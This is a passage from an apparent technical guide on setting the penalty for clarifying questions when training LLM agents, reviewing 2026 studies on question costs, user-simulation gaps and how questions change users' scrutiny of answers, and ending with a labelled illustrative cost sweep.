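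In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Compared with a version that ignored how each question affected the other tasks, its cost was 2.3% lower with four tasks and 12.1% lower with 48.

A smaller experiment used real language-model agents to choose suppliers, with a script playing the person. When the person was rarely free and searches were expensive, the coordinated agents averaged 3.0 questions and 3.6 searches per set of four tasks. Agents that ignored each other asked all four questions and never searched. Coordination saved 11.2% on average, but the saving varied so much across the ten sets that the model's prediction of 9.4% is probably better evidence.

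The model assumes that agents never guess and that people always answer correctly. Real people also tend to check their messages in batches and answer several at once, so it may be better for agents to have their questions ready for those moments. Even so, the model shows that the right cost depends on who else is waiting, and a fixed cost in the training reward can't reflect that.

### Charging by type of question

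Some questions are harder to answer than others, so a designer could penalize them by different amounts. *Ask When It Pays*, from June 2026, does this for simulated robots that search for one particular object, such as one of several laptops in a house. The penalties are 0.182 for a question about the object's appearance, 0.162 for the room it is in, 0.240 for directions and 0.103 for confirmation that the robot has found it. Asking for directions once multiplies a successful search's score by 0.79, and asking for confirmation once multiplies it by 0.90.

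The charges are based on navigation instructions and dialogues written by people. A small language model rated how much each kind of clue would narrow the search, and more informative clues got higher charges. The charges therefore measure how much help the robot received, which makes sense for a benchmark of independent navigation, but not how much effort the person made. For example, confirmation has the lowest charge, even though someone who can name the right room from the sofa may have to get up to confirm that the robot has found the right laptop.

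The team tested existing agents with and without cost-aware rules for asking. With the rules, one agent, GTA, went from 8.25 questions per search to 3.44, and its success rate barely changed (26.7% to 26.0%). Another, COIN, stopped asking for directions, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. These agents followed prompts and weren't trained on the charges, so the results don't show what the charges would do as a reward.

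For an agent that serves users, it would be better to base the charges on measured effort. A designer can time a few dozen people answering each type of question. Choosing between two flights takes seconds, but finding a frequent-flyer number may take minutes. The charge should be high when the agent asks about something the user probably doesn't know, since the user spends time looking and the agent may still learn nothing. *Asking What Matters* found that people could usually answer questions about behavior they had observed, but not questions about a program's internal state.

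### Giving the agent its cost

A model that is given the cost of a question in its prompt, like the one Berant and colleagues trained, can adjust how often it asks. Their agent could also answer several interpretations at once instead of asking. If there were two Friday flights, for example, a traveller who asked for the price of "the Friday flight" could get both prices without having to answer a question. A cost per word discouraged long answers of this kind.

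For each training question, the team generated 192 conversations under nine combinations of the two costs. For each combination, they looked for the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant, and trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging keeps them from choosing a sequence that scored well only because of a lucky guess, which can happen under GRPO.

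On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model's average reward was 54.32, compared with 45.48 for always asking and 42.44 for never asking. Part of that lead came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. The model also adjusted to costs it had not seen in training, asking at rates between those for the neighboring costs.

Training may be less necessary with newer models. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the stated cost rose, without special training. It asked in 33.86% of conversations at a cost of 0 and in 22.42% at a cost of 20. It's therefore worth testing a current model with a stated cost before training one.

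This method works better than a fixed cost when a person's attention is shared, because the software can raise the cost when questions are waiting and lower it when the queue is empty. Someone still has to choose the cost values. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that for future work.

### What questions do to people

A question can also change how carefully people read the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, and answered the other half immediately.

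Two of the three answers each person saw contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant who chose to install the lock themselves got a plan that followed this choice, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and the deadline was one week.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
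| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that questions made people miss more mistakes overall. Acceptance of correct and faulty answers rose by similar amounts, which suggests that people became more accepting in general rather than worse at telling the two apart.

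The clearer result comes from within the group that answered questions. They named 23% of the mistakes in parts of the plan that a question had covered and 37% of the mistakes elsewhere, a significant difference. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the covered parts, or they may have named fewer mistakes there because those parts matched a preference they had just stated. The study can't separate the two explanations.

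At these acceptance rates, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by a quarter just to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). These decisions were imaginary, and people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. But a designer who rewards questions because users are more satisfied would miss that users also accept faulty answers more often. A sensible precaution is for the agent to check whatever it has just asked about against the user's requirements. After asking "The 9:10 or the 17:40?", it should make sure that the chosen flight is within the budget.

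### Simulated users and real ones

Real users get tired, misremember things and sometimes don't know the answer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to be more cooperative, give more details up front and complain less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulated users.

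These differences can make a question seem more or less valuable than it is. A simulated user who volunteers details makes questions look less necessary, while one who always knows the answer makes them look more useful. Suppose an agent is guessing between two flights and earns a reward of 1 for the right one. If a simulated user always answers correctly, asking raises the chance of getting the right flight from 50% to 100%, so the answer is worth 0.5. Now suppose 20% of real users don't know which flight they need, leaving the agent to guess, and 10% name the wrong one. Asking then leads to the right flight 80% of the time, so the answer is worth only 0.3. With a cost of 0.4 per question, the agent should ask the simulated user but not the real ones.

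The gap between simulated and real users varies, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Success also differed between groups, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A cost that works well on average may therefore work badly for some users.

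Simulated users can be unreliable too. Li and colleagues found that 78% of their simulated users' replies to agents' questions added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a reply that contradicted the task scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs.

If an agent does worse with real people, lowering the cost of a question so that it asks more may not help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, the success rate of an agent trained with ideal users fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on customer-service tasks when the software hid about 40% of the user's sentences. On a separate set of booking tasks, a prompt made the trained agent ask five times as often after a sentence went missing, but its success rate fell by 1.2 points. Training with these less informative users didn't reliably help either. A method that had the agent write down what it needed and what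 was still missing worked better. With it, a small model trained and tested on such users succeeded in 76.8% of bookings, compared with 72.0% under GRPO.

Training with simulated users can still carry over to people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained an assistant entirely on simulated conversations, then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The task was to describe a picture well enough for an image generator to recreate it. The trained assistant helped people match the picture more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

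### Sweeping the cost

Since no formula gives the right cost exactly, the designer should try several and compare the results:

1. Estimate the real cost of a question from the person's time and the harm of a mistake.
2. Pick about five training costs, from zero to well above that estimate, and train an agent with each from the same checkpoint. An agent that takes the cost as an input needs only one training run.
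3. Plot success against the number of questions per task.
4. Rerun the probe set for each agent and check for over-asking, routine offers and needless permission requests, redundant questions, and help-avoidance.
5. Choose a point according to the stakes, then test it with people.

Three training runs with identical settings in *Not Every User Says It All* differed by as much as 6.1 points, so each run is worth repeating.

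These invented results are for the flight agent. The last two columns add up the user's time over 100 tasks, with 30 seconds for each question and either 5 or 50 minutes for each mistake:

| Training cost | Questions per task | Success | Ask rate, clear tasks | Replies with a routine offer | Redundant questions | Recall | Minutes lost, refundable fare | Minutes lost, nonrefundable fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
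| 0 | 2.4 | 93% | 45% | 30% | 25% | 90% | 155 | 470 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 92% | 15% | 8% | 9% | 88% | 100 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 89% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 81% | 90 | 585 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 80% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 55% | 120 | 1,020 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% | none asked | 0% | 150 | 1,500 |

For refundable fares, the best training cost is 0.1. Lowering it to 0.03 adds 50 questions per 100 tasks and prevents three mistakes, or 0.06 mistakes per extra question. That isn't enough to justify the extra questions for refundable fares, where a question costs a tenth as much as a mistake, but it is for nonrefundable fares, where a question costs a hundredth as much. The designer could use a separate agent for each kind of fare, or one agent that takes the cost as an input.

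The best training penalty won't always match the real cost of a question this closely. GRPO can make a penalty of 0.01 act like one of 0.4, so the designer should adjust the penalty based on measured results. If success and the number of questions both drop suddenly between two neighboring penalties, asking may have collapsed, and it's worth training another agent with a penalty in between.

The probe set can also reveal problems that the penalty for asking doesn't cause. If the rate of redundant questions stays at 25% at every penalty used in training, the agent may be losing track of facts in a long conversation. Permission requests still need to be counted separately.

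For the final test, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. The designer should check whether the agents still rank in the same order. With about 200 tasks per agent, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 80%, but it needs nearly 700 to have the same chance of detecting a drop to 85%. The test should also record how long people take to reply, how often they give up, and how many faulty bookings they accept.
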